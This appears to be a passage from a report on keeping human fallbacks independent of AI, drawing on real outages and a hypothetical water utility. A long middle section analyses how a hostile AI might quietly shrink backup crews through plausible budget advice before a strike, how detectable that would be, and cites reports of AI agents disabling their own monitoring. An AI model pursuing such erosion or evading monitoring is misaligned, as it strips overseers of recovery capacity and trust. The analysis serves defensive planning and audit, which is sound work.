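Staff at the Swanwick control centre then took over. They could type flight data straight into the controllers' system without using either processor, so this human fallback was independent of the fault. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel heard of no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure.

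The fallback was far too small, however. Swanwick had seven terminals, which staff normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour on them, but a typical busy hour brought 700 to 800, which would have taken 12 or 13 hours to type in. A second control centre at Prestwick had terminals too, but nobody had trained its staff to enter complete plans.

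The controllers could work from stored data for a while, because their system holds flight data for the next four hours. But that data starts to go out of date as soon as processing stops, because aircraft change speed, route and height. NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand, so it had to let fewer aircraft take off. Restrictions began at 11:00 with a limit of 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 the limit was 30. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

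Disruption also creates more work for the people coping with it. Airlines often change their plans to avoid the worst delays, and staff then have to enter those changes too. A utility's staff could face similar extra work if residents heard that the pumps had failed and all filled their baths. A fallback that could barely handle an ordinary day might not handle the added work.

NATS calculated that matching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months of the year and cost £10.75 million annually. The extra staff would have to prevent a failure as expensive as this one every seven to nine years to cover their cost. The case for hiring them is weaker still, because 80% capacity wouldn't prevent all the losses, and NATS expected so much typing to introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that the full expansion wasn't justified but asked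 NATS to look for smaller improvements.

The comparison also depends on whose costs are included. NATS would have to pay the extra staff, but airlines and passengers bore most of the losses in 2023. Similarly, a water utility that compares the cost of a bigger crew only with its own lost revenue would leave out the cost to a hospital without water.

### Repairers cut off by the failure

Unlike the air traffic engineers, who could still telephone each other, engineers at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, had trouble doing so during an outage in July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator, describes how staff deleted a filter from some of the company's routers while tidying up the routers' settings. The filter had limited the routing information that reached the core routers, which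 carried mobile, home telephone and internet traffic alike. Without it, the core routers were overwhelmed and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for about a day.

Rogers engineers needed the network to repair it. They normally reached distant equipment through a separate management network, but its traffic ran over the core that had just failed. The operations centre had no connection from another company. Staff also relied on Rogers for their mobile phones and internet, so Rogers had to send competitors' SIM cards to its sites and dispatch people to work on the routers in person. Without the error logs, the engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had also made several other changes that night and couldn't easily tell which to undo.

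A risk-scoring algorithm contributed to the mistake. Rogers first rated its seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but after the early phases went well, the algorithm downgraded the sixth to low, which allowed staff to skip laboratory tests and senior approval. The earlier successes were poor evidence about the sixth phase's risk because that phase removed a protection that had been in place until then. An AI that rates the risk of its own updates could make the same error after several successful updates.

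Many customers couldn't call 911 either, partly because Rogers' radio masts were still working. Phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another company's network, even though the masts couldn't put the calls through. Similarly, a crew tablet with two SIM cards might stay on the first network because it shows a full signal, even though no data is getting through. A test that switches the first network off completely wouldn't reveal this problem.

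Police, fire and ambulance crews in the United States have their own network, FirstNet, which Congress created to fix communication problems exposed by the attacks of 11 September 2001. AT&T runs it under contract. On 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee installed a misconfigured piece of equipment, and three minutes later an automatic safeguard disconnected every device on AT&T's network, including FirstNet's. This happened even though FirstNet's federal overseer had told Congress that the network had its own core, separate from AT&T's commercial one. The FCC, the US communications regulator, reports in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage* (2024) that the outage affected more than 125 million devices and that more than 25,000 calls to 911 failed.

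The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's Nationwide Public Safety Broadband Network Outage* (2024) questions whether the two cores are fully separate. AT&T restored FirstNet's equipment first, after about two and a quarter hours. AT&T's contract requires the network to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, so this outage used up more than two and a half years' allowance. In *FirstNet Authority Update on Network Outage Task Force*, Wassel, who heads the FirstNet Authority, acknowledged that the network had fallen short of public safety's standards that day.

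Many responders had to discover the problem themselves. Nine of the ten agencies that the inspector general's staff interviewed had heard nothing from AT&T or FirstNet's overseer when the outage occurred. AT&T began notifying FirstNet customers 53 minutes after it had restored the equipment. The utility's crew could also hear nothing if the alarm that calls them out travels over the failed network. It would be safer for the control system to send the duty operator a short message every ten minutes, and for the operator to treat a missing message as an alarm.

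### Seven layers to check

NATS's investigators wrote that constant changes made it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of how its systems fit together. They classed this as a minor finding, but the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel considered it a major one. A water utility has fewer systems and can examine them one layer at a time. The examples in the table are invented.

| Layer | How one fault could stop the AI and the crew | What the crew could use instead |
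|---|---|---|
| Power | A power cut stops the AI's servers and the electric pumps | Diesel generators at the most important stations |
| Telecoms | The AI's commands and the crew's calls use the same network | Handheld radios, or phones on another network |
| Login | One service checks the AI's permissions and the crew's door badges | Metal keys, and a local password in a sealed envelope |
| Cloud | The AI and the crew's online manual run in the same data centre | A printed manual |
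| Data | The AI and the crew's maps draw on the same faulty records | Gauges and labels on the equipment |
| Model vendor | The crew's assistant runs on the same company's model as the AI | A simple spreadsheet, or a call to a retired operator |
| Software updates | One bad update reaches the station panels and the crew's tablets overnight | Tablets that receive each update a week later |

A power cut can disable the fallback too, because switching an electric pump to local control doesn't help if the pump has no electricity. Generators solve this only if fuel can still reach them during the power cut, which it may not if the fuel depot relies on an electric pump.

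Login is an easy dependency to overlook. During the air traffic failure, an on-call engineer spent an hour and a half travelling to Swanwick to do a restart that was impossible remotely. The design of the system then made it hard to verify the engineer's password details. The utility should check in advance that its operators can log in at a pumping station when the central login service is down.

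Changing the model vendor, as the comparisons between companies' models suggest, does more against outages than against mistakes.

Updates and network changes are risky because they can affect many sites at once. Two large failures in November 2026 followed routine changes, and nobody has linked either to AI. Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day on 12 November. According to Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, Microsoft's early explanation was that a network upgrade had introduced a fault, which stayed dormant until a later change exposed it. The upgrade was therefore the conditioning event and the later change was the trigger. A crew whose duty roster and telephone list existed only in those services would have lost both, even if its AI had come from another company.

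The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States for more than four hours. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that a flood of connection attempts destabilised 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. The FAA had expanded an AI planning system nationwide three days earlier, but officials did not connect it with the failure. Roda notes that the network has a design weakness because it carries both the FAA's main and backup communications.

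The companies involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse when a circuit moved from copper wire to fibre. The router's maker says the router worked as the installer had configured it. The head of the FAA told Congress the trouble came from installing a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Whichever account is right, a change at one site could disrupt distant control centres because they all shared a network. On more than 60 other routers of the same make, the FAA also switched off the function that had caused the flood.

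Old equipment probably won't share a new system's faults, but it can be hard to maintain as a fallback. L3Harris calls the copper lines "increasingly unsupportable", and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel understood that by 2030 retirements would in effect have removed the expertise needed to keep NATS's existing flight-data systems running. A utility that plans to fall back on its old control panels needs to know who will still make the parts and be able to fit them.

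### AI with access to the backups

Copies of data need separate permissions as well as separate buildings. Suppose the utility keeps its plant records in one city and a backup in another. The two data centres share no power supply, network or flood risk, but the AI can delete files in both from one account. Someone asks it to free up storage space, and it deletes files that look old but are the live records, then deletes the backup copies because they look like duplicates.

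People can make this kind of mistake without AI, as the Rogers engineers did when they removed a filter while cleaning up. An AI agent could make it faster and in more places. Roda writes that incidents over the past year have shown AI tools making changes faster than people can check or fully understand them. An approval step helps only if the approver has time to check what the change will delete.

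Automatic copying gives no protection if it also copies deletions. At least one backup should be inaccessible to every account the AI can use, including any account that could grant it more permissions. The simplest version is a disk that someone unplugs and locks in a cupboard each week. This guards against both honest mistakes and a misaligned AI, and at worst the utility loses a week's changes. Someone also has to restore the records from the disk now and then, on a computer the AI doesn't control, to check that they are complete and readable.

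### Restart loops

A system is in a **restart loop** if it needs a service in order to start, and people need the system's help to restore that service. AI makes such loops more likely. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky point out in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI increasingly helps to run power grids and communications networks, but also depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications.

The imaginary water utility and its AI could easily depend on each other. Suppose the data centre that hosts the AI cools its servers with water from the utility's mains. If a fault stops the pumps, the pressure drops and the data centre shuts down to avoid overheating. The AI then can't restart the pumps, because its servers need the water those pumps supply. The crew can break this loop by manually starting the pumping station that supplies the data centre, if they know which one it is.

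A loop through several companies would be harder to spot. The power company might also use an AI in that data centre to decide how to restore electricity after a blackout. It would then need the data centre, which would need water, and the water pumps would need electricity. Each company could have a sensible recovery plan that assumed the other two were working.

To find these loops, the utility can list everything each system needs to start. If a chain of these needs leads back to where it began, it is a loop. A system often needs different things to start than to keep running. For example, a server may check a password with a central service only when it boots, so it can run for years before anyone notices that it can't restart alone. An ordinary disconnection drill could miss this too, because everything around the AI is still working when the crew turns it back on. The utility also has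 to test a start with the supporting services off, perhaps on a spare copy of the system.

At least one step in every loop needs a manual start, with enough fuel or battery power to last until the next step is working. Suppose, as before, that a practised crew needs eight hours to reach all twenty stations. If the local phone masts have four hours of battery power, crew members will lose contact with each other halfway through.

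In a related problem, the British air traffic system failed every time its engineers reconnected it. A message switch passed flight plans to the processors and kept each plan in a queue until a processor confirmed handling it. The processors had shut down before they could confirm the plan for the flight to Paris, so it stayed at the front of the queue. Both systems were working as designed when, each time the engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again and the processor shut down again.

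NATS's engineers knew each system well but didn't fully understand the link between them. They called Frequentis Comsoft more than four hours after the failure began, and its engineers worked out within about half an hour that the solution was to move the faulty flight plan to another queue. An AI could get stuck the same way if it always reloaded the sensor reading that had crashed it. The crew needs written instructions for starting the AI without its most recent data.

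Recovery can take much longer than the repair. AT&T took close to two hours to undo its mistake, but at least twelve to restore service fully, because millions of phones tried to register at the same time and overwhelmed the system that admits them. Rogers reconnected its phones gradually to avoid a similar surge. When an AI company recovers from an outage, its customers' systems may all try to reconnect at once too. The utility should keep the crew at the stations until the AI has run the pumps steadily for a few hours, even if the vendor has already announced a fix.

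### When a second supplier helps

A large sheriff's department barely noticed the FirstNet outage because the routers in its patrol cars also held SIM cards for another supplier's separate national network, and switched to it automatically when FirstNet failed. A police department whose officers had used landlines and their personal phones during the outage told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that it would struggle to afford the same arrangement.

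Different phone brands can share a network. The AT&T failure also cut off customers of Cricket and of other phone companies that use AT&T's network. In Canada, the Rogers failure affected customers of Fido and Chatr, which are Rogers brands. A utility that bought its second SIM cards from a company using the same network as its first would still have depended on that one network.

AI services can also depend on the same company without their customers realising it. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which many websites use to deliver and protect their pages, affected several AI services. Two AI vendors with separate models and data centres can still fail together if both route their traffic through the same company. Pendleton and colleagues also worry about how much investment and computing is concentrated in a few firms.

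A company that two suppliers both depend on can remove most of the benefit of having the second supplier, even if that company is very reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that two AI services are each down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, they will be down together for about half a minute a year. If both also need a third company that is down 0.01% of the time, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year, roughly a hundred times as long. Adding a third AI service that used the same company would make almost no difference.

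Buying different makes of equipment for the same network may not help either. Rogers used one manufacturer's routers in its core and another's in the layer that fed it, and a mistake in one set crashed the other. By contrast, British military flights carried on largely as normal in August 2023, partly because their controllers didn't get flight information from the system that failed. A second supplier protects a utility only if it can do the whole job while the first is down or sending it bad data.

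Even a fully independent backup supplier may not have enough capacity for every customer that needs it at once. Suppose fifty utilities use the same AI vendor and have all chosen the same standby vendor, which can take on only ten of them. If each utility tested the switch separately, all fifty tests would succeed. But if the first vendor failed, all fifty would switch on the same day, and the standby would be unable to serve forty of them.

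A contractor's emergency crew has the same limitation. Five neighbouring utilities might all contract with one crew, which would be fine if a pump-house fire affected only one of them. But if all five used the same AI vendor, an outage there could make them all call the contractor within the hour. The vendor's engineers might be just as hard to reach, which would matter a good deal if only they knew how to fix the problem, as in the air traffic failure.

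The utility should therefore ask a standby supplier how many other customers would need it at once, who would be served first, and whether the contract reserves any capacity. It should also ask which other companies the supplier depends on, and require notice if those companies change. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, told senators after the November failure that the FAA had to oversee its contractors more strictly, according to AP's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). A small utility has much less power over a large AI company than the FAA has over L3Harris, and may not get full answers. If it doesn't, it should assume the standby will be unavailable when the AI fails, and keep enough of its own staff to run the most important stations.

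## Could an AI erode the fallback before a strike?

An AI might be able to undermine the pump crew by advising the utility to spend slightly less on it each year, without tampering with the crew's manual or calendar. **Quiet erosion** is the gradual loss of fallback capacity through decisions that each look reasonable. Organisations often erode their own fallbacks this way, so deliberate erosion by an AI would be hard to tell from ordinary cost-cutting.

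### Where the worry comes from

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) imagines AI systems that come to seek influence because behaving well in training is a good way to get it. At first they make themselves useful, partly by offering "apparently-reasonable policy recommendations" so that more people consult them. Meanwhile, society hands over more of its work, until it could no longer recover if many automated systems went wrong at about the same time (a correlated automation failure). From then on, the influence-seeking systems have less reason to behave well. Christiano expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and doubted that unaided people could withstand it without a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines.

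*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI seeking power. Employers and governments replace people because machines are cheaper or better, and institutions that served people because they needed their work lose that reason to serve them. One mechanism the paper describes, anticipatory disinvestment, applies directly to human fallbacks. Employers and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to take over the task, even before the machine can do it. A young engineer at the utility who expects AI to run the pumps permanently has little reason to spend years learning to run them by hand.

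Neither work describes an AI that deliberately shrinks a backup crew. That idea combines the motive Christiano describes with a mechanism like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it requires more assumptions than either account alone.

| Premise | What it would mean at the utility | Needed if nobody intends the erosion? |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice shapes budgets | The AI drafts the crew's annual budget | Yes, if the AI is to be the cause |
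| People follow the advice | Managers approve the draft with few changes | Yes |
| The cuts look ordinary | Each cut saves money and breaks no rule | Yes |
| The cuts recur across many organisations | Neighbouring utilities get the same advice | Only for a regional disaster |
| The aim survives model replacement | Each new version of the AI pushes the same way | No |
| Nobody notices in time | The crew is too small before anyone counts it | Yes |

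Arguments with this many steps are easy to overrate. If each of the six premises had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be only 26%.

### Advice that moves money

Officials already use AI to look for cuts. In June 2025, ProPublica reported that an engineer at DOGE, a cost-cutting office of the US government, had built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. He finished the first version on his second day in the job. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, at least two dozen of which the department had since cancelled. It processed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what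 it says." The department said its own staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any, so it is unclear how much the tool influenced the cancellations.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Republicans and Democrats to act as a city's mayor and divide a budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant made a first division, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The participants didn't know that the researchers had told some chatbots to lean liberal and others conservative. On average, Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to a liberal one took an average of 6.6 points from public safety. If public safety had started with a quarter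 of the budget, it would have lost about a quarter of its money.

About 54% of the people given a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gave some protection. It also used GPT-3.5, which companies have long since replaced, and measured only the immediate effect on people spending imaginary money. A utility's finance director can check the AI's advice against last year's accounts and with colleagues and the board, but may consult it every year about a crew that few managers have ever seen at work.

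Managers may also follow the AI because otherwise they would have no answer. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. Without a drill, perhaps nobody at the utility can tell how many people it needs to run twenty stations for a week. If the AI confidently gives a number, it could persuade managers that they don't need the drill.

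*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed an AI's advice even when clear evidence contradicted it, and left themselves and others worse off. But people don't always defer to AI, and the paper also warns that rejecting good advice can do as much harm. A manager who distrusts the AI's proposed cuts might also ignore its warning that the crew is too small.

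Sometimes people decide first and use AI to find the reasons. The federal court for the Southern District of New York (2026) describes how two DOGE employees reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2025. The agency's staff had marked some grants as unconnected with diversity programmes. One DOGE employee gave ChatGPT a short description of each of these and asked whether it "relate[d] at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. He testified that he was looking for more grants to terminate. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It also flagged a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's heating and cooling system, and DOGE then cancelled the grant (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*). A utility board that already wanted a cheaper crew could just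 as easily get an AI to argue for one.

### A preference for AI-written proposals

The utility might also let an AI rank spending proposals, such as the operators' case for keeping their crew and a case for more automation written by a vendor's AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that models tend to prefer text written by models. They gave five models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by an AI, and asked which item to choose. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it for 89% of products, while human judges chose it for 36%. For papers the figures were 78% and 61%, and for films 70% and 58%.

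Only thirteen people served as judges, and none of the choices involved a budget. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the models were reacting to AI authorship itself. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that experts had typically written the human product descriptions and abstracts, which makes careless human writing a less likely explanation. The operators would have reason to worry whatever the cause, because their proposal could lose marks for its style.

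A second company's model would probably have the same taste. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model especially favoured its own writing. Across all three kinds of text, models chose their own version only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design could reliably have detected a difference of about 3.4 points, and any smaller one would be tiny compared with the preference that the models share. Żatuchin also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that a related bias, models' preference for their own answers, shrank by a third to a half when they rewrote all the answers in one style. Putting every budget proposal into the same format might therefore help the operators somewhat.

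### Five small cuts

In an invented example, a larger utility has a crew of 40 and needs at least 28 people to run its pumps by hand, in four shifts of seven. Each year the AI recommends cutting the crew by 8%, and the board agrees. Fractions in the crew numbers stand for part-time posts.

| Year | Crew after the cut | Posts lost that year | Margin above 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | – | 12 |
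| 1 | 36.8 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 28.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 26.4 | 2.3 | −1.6 |

The smallest of the five cuts leaves the utility without a full crew. A manager who compares each budget only with the previous one sees the same modest 8% cut every time, and has to compare the budget with the minimum to see the problem.

Headcount can also hide a loss of skill. If the utility trims each person's practice hours by 8% a year as well, the crew's total practice falls to 51% of its original level after four years, even though the headcount still looks sufficient. Because the training and staffing budgets may belong to different departments, nobody may multiply headcount by hours per person and see the drop.

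The reasons for such cuts can sound sensible. ProPublica reports that the Veterans Affairs tool recommended dropping a contract for internet connections because they were "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". In another case, its output described some compliance work as essential to accurate medical records but marked the contract for cancellation as a "soft service". A crew that spends nearly every day on other work would look even further removed from supplying water.

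Slanted advice need not sound pushy either. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the persuasion techniques of the biased and neutral chatbots. The chatbots differed in the subjects they chose to discuss. The conservative one, for instance, talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices. An AI that dwelt on the expense of idle staff and seldom mentioned the danger of a hospital without water could mislead the board even if every sentence were accurate.

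### The same advice next door

Christiano's scenario requires many organisations to lose their fallbacks at once. This is more plausible if they share software than if each makes its own mistakes. The engineer behind the Veterans Affairs tool posted his code online so that others could use and improve it, and he would have been pleased if the whole federal government had run it. Every agency that ran it would have inherited the same narrow idea of what counts as essential.

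Competition pushes in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep costly human oversight to lose ground to firms that don't. This pressure should be weaker on a water utility, which usually has no local competitor, but a regulator that compares utilities' costs could reproduce some of it, because the first utility to cut its crew would make the others look wasteful.

Utilities that lend each other staff in emergencies would lose more than is visible in their individual budgets. Suppose five utilities each have a crew of 40 and need at least 28, so each can spare 12 people, for a total of 60. After four years of 8% annual cuts, each still meets its own minimum, but the five together can spare only about three people. Each board may have approved the cuts partly because it expected to be able to borrow staff from the others.

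### Would the aim outlast the model?

AI companies replace their models frequently, so a five-year plan would span several models. The weakest premise in the argument for deliberate erosion is that each new model would share the aim and either know about the plan or work it out afresh.

One reason to take it seriously, according to Christiano, is that influence is useful for many different goals, so successive models could each come to seek it without inheriting anything from the last. But Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such models, and noted that it might instead settle on roughly the right behaviour before a model became sophisticated enough to seek influence. The shared taste that Żatuchin describes shows that models from different companies can have the same preferences without coordinating, but liking the same style of prose is very weak evidence that they share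 a plan.

However, the fallback can erode quietly even if no aim survives from one version of the AI to the next. The utility's instruction to reduce costs remains in place through every version, and each new model uses last year's budget as its starting point. The utility's own instructions and records therefore explain five years of steady cuts better than a plot by the AI does.

### Noticing and reversing

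In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that a world with many AI systems could become too complicated for people to follow, because people would also automate the work of understanding each field well enough to use AI in it. That may be true of a financial market, but at the utility, anyone who knows the minimum staffing level can check it against the staff list in five minutes.

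Acting on warning signs is harder than noticing them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. At Veterans Affairs, before DOGE's AI tool existed, staff who wanted to keep a contract sometimes had only hours to respond, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. Under that limit, an experienced operator could struggle to explain why a utility needs a valve unused since 2019.

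Restoring a crew also takes longer than cutting it. If recruits need two years of training, a utility that discovers the shortage in year five will not have a full crew until year seven. For a single pump crew, the main obstacle to rebuilding is likely to be the next year's budget. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a more extreme case, in which people have delegated so much that "you don't have any other options" and can no longer undo the change. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because the companies that gain from replacing people can use their wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them.

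### Backups that people gave up

People have dismantled good backups without AI being involved. In 2010, the United States shut down Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft used to find their position. GPS was more accurate, so keeping Loran-C seemed to mean paying twice for the same service. Shutting it down saved the government money but removed an unusually independent fallback, since the two systems had few weaknesses in common. GPS signals come from satellites, are very faint by the time they reach the ground, and are easy to jam, while Loran-C's signals were powerful and didn't depend on satellites.

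The US Navy let an even older backup lapse in the late 1990s, when its academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The academy brought the subject back in 2015 amid concern about attacks on GPS. The Navy was lucky that the skill had survived elsewhere, for example among merchant officers. A utility whose hand-operated valves are unique to its own stations would have more trouble finding an outside teacher.

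A cost-minimising AI could make the same choices for an equally innocent reason. Suppose, for illustration, that the crew of 40 costs £2 million a year and prevents a £150 million disaster about once in fifty years. It then saves an average of £3 million a year, which is well above its cost. But there is an 82% chance that ten years of the utility's records contain no prevented disaster. An AI that learned only from those records would usually find a cost of £2 million a year and no savings, as would a human accountant using the same records.

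More data could make the AI a better judge than the accountant. Ten years of pooled records from fifty similar utilities would contain about ten such disasters. The board would then have to accept that what happened in other towns could happen in its own, and a list of those towns would make that easier to argue.

Sometimes a smaller fallback is the right choice, so an AI that never recommended reducing one would also be giving bad advice. After the British air traffic failure of 2023, for example, NATS had good reasons not to hire some 200 extra people to type in flight plans.

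### What a cut reveals about motive

Honest and hostile advisers would often recommend the same cuts, so a recommended cut is weak evidence of which kind the utility has. Suppose managers start with a 1% suspicion that the AI is working against the crew. A hostile AI would recommend a cut in 90% of years and an honest one in 80% (both figures are invented). One recommendation would then raise the suspicion to about 1.1%, and five in a row, treated as independent evidence, would raise it to only about 1.8%.

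Advice that makes no financial sense would be stronger evidence that the AI is hostile. If it recommended throwing away the metal keys to the pumping stations, which cost almost nothing to keep, managers should ask why. Suppose a hostile AI would do this 20% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time. The recommendation would then raise the same 1% suspicion to about 17%. But a careful hostile AI would leave the keys alone and recommend only cuts that save money.

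Asking the AI to explain itself may not reveal its reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring, and that the company had no "satisfying explanation" yet. A water company is far less likely than OpenAI to work out why its AI advises against stocking spare parts.

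The utility therefore needs a rule that protects the fallback from both honest mistakes and sabotage. It can write down the minimum crew, practice hours and spare parts the fallback needs, and require a named person to approve anything lower. This would work provided that the AI doesn't also calculate the minimums.

### When human attackers went for the fallback

Human attackers have recognised the value of disabling a victim's means of recovery. In December 2015, hackers cut off the electricity supplied by three regional companies in Ukraine. They also damaged operators' computers and the equipment for controlling substations remotely, interfered with backup power, and tied up the telephone lines that customers needed to report the outage. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual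 controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. A utility that had spent five years cutting both to save money would have taken much longer to restore power.

In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to reach the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These separate computers shut equipment down automatically when conditions become dangerous, whereas the fallback in Ukraine had depended on crews. The controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. If the attackers had silently disabled the controllers, the plant could have kept running normally, with the fault hidden until the controllers were needed.

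Ransomware gangs lock a victim's data and demand payment. They commonly try to destroy the backups too, because a company that can restore its own files has much less reason to pay. The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro refused to pay after a ransomware attack in 2019. Its staff kept many operations going by hand while the company rebuilt its systems from backups.

These cases support the claim that an intelligent opponent would want to weaken a fallback, but not the claim that it would do so through budgets. The hackers in all three cases broke into systems and damaged them, and they are not known to have persuaded any victim to employ fewer people. An AI that advises on spending has an opportunity that those hackers lacked, but no documented case shows an AI using it to prepare a strike.

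### Would a capable AI need this?

An AI that could block roads, impersonate managers or defeat any human response wouldn't need to wait for a crew to shrink from 40 people to 26. Christiano accepts that very rapid progress would look more like the familiar story of a sudden takeover, with less time for society to come to depend on AI beforehand. A five-year erosion matters mainly if AI spends years able to advise boards and cause serious failures but unable to overcome a prepared opponent.

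A hostile AI that appears suddenly could still benefit from erosion already under way. If utilities have spent a decade cutting their crews for ordinary reasons, an AI that appears in the tenth year would only have to learn which crews are too small, much as it could look for dates in the calendar without cover. This scenario doesn't need the least plausible premise, that an aim survives from one model to the next.

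Long plans also carry a risk of exposure. As an invented example, suppose an AI steers budgets at 100 utilities for five years and has a 5% chance of being discovered at each one each year, independent of the others. Somebody would almost certainly catch it. If the annual chance at each utility were 0.1%, the overall chance of discovery would fall to about 39%, which might still deter an AI that had much to lose. The real annual chance could be very low, because the AI would need no stolen passwords or secret messages, and an investigator would find only budget memos with plausible arithmetic.

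An AI failure might interrupt the erosion before anyone exposes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. Quiet erosion also depends on a lack of interruptions. With the 10% annual chance of AI failure used in the joint-failure example, the utility has about a 41% chance of at least one failure in five years, and a crew that has just saved the town's water supply is unlikely to lose 8% of its budget the next spring. But the better the AI runs the pumps, the less often the utility will be reminded that it needs the crew. Christiano makes a related point about warning shots, that a society good at stopping small failures may never experience the medium-sized one that would prompt it to act.

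Rival AIs might object to the cuts, and a utility could ask another company's model to argue for keeping the crew. That would be cheap and probably useful, particularly if the utility gave the model the minimum crew size and the cost of a long outage. Asking for a general opinion of two polished proposals would be less useful, because models share a preference for AI-written text. Christiano also warns that any defence against influence-seeking AI must rest on a better understanding than the AI has. If people have to automate that defence, the same influence-seeking could arise in it.

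Human institutions have so far been rather good at uncovering AI-assisted cuts, though usually after the cuts were made. A journalist obtained the Veterans Affairs code. Grant recipients sued over the humanities cuts, and the case made the ChatGPT questions and the spreadsheets public. But the victims of those cuts knew at once what they had lost. When a utility has just dropped from 28.7 emergency workers to 26.4, its residents have no reason to sue, because they still have water and their bills are slightly lower.

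## How can a fallback's independence be audited?

The utility can't tell from a year without incidents whether its fallback still works, so someone has to check. An ordinary audit would confirm that the manual exists, the crew members are certified and the drills took place. An audit of independence has to determine whether whatever stops the AI would also stop the crew from taking over.

The utility could audit its fallback's independence in six steps. It would define the service that people must be able to provide, list everything they share with the AI, and choose a defence for each shared item. It would then run the plant without the AI, deliberately introduce errors to see whether staff find them, and check past budgets against a fixed minimum.

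### What regulators ask for

Government agencies already recommend parts of this. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary advice on using AI in the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It advises operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and to explain in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace the AI.

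However, the guidance doesn't call for operators to rehearse running without AI. It does call for clear procedures, but not for a record of who or what wrote them. A utility could follow all of it and still give its crew a manual that repeats the AI's mistakes.

Advice on cyberattacks calls for more rehearsal. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, issued jointly with the FBI and two other federal bodies, urges operators to practise running equipment by hand and to test their standby systems routinely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) says operators should be able to cut their vital control systems off from all other networks for three months and still provide essential services. During that time, staff would do by hand most of the automated work that normally crosses between the networks.

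CISA launched its own version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA asks operators to plan for isolation lasting "weeks to months" and to practise switching to manual operation. TechTarget reports that CISA has also promised targeted assessments of what prevents operators from isolating their systems. None of this is binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to be difficult to ignore after an incident (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

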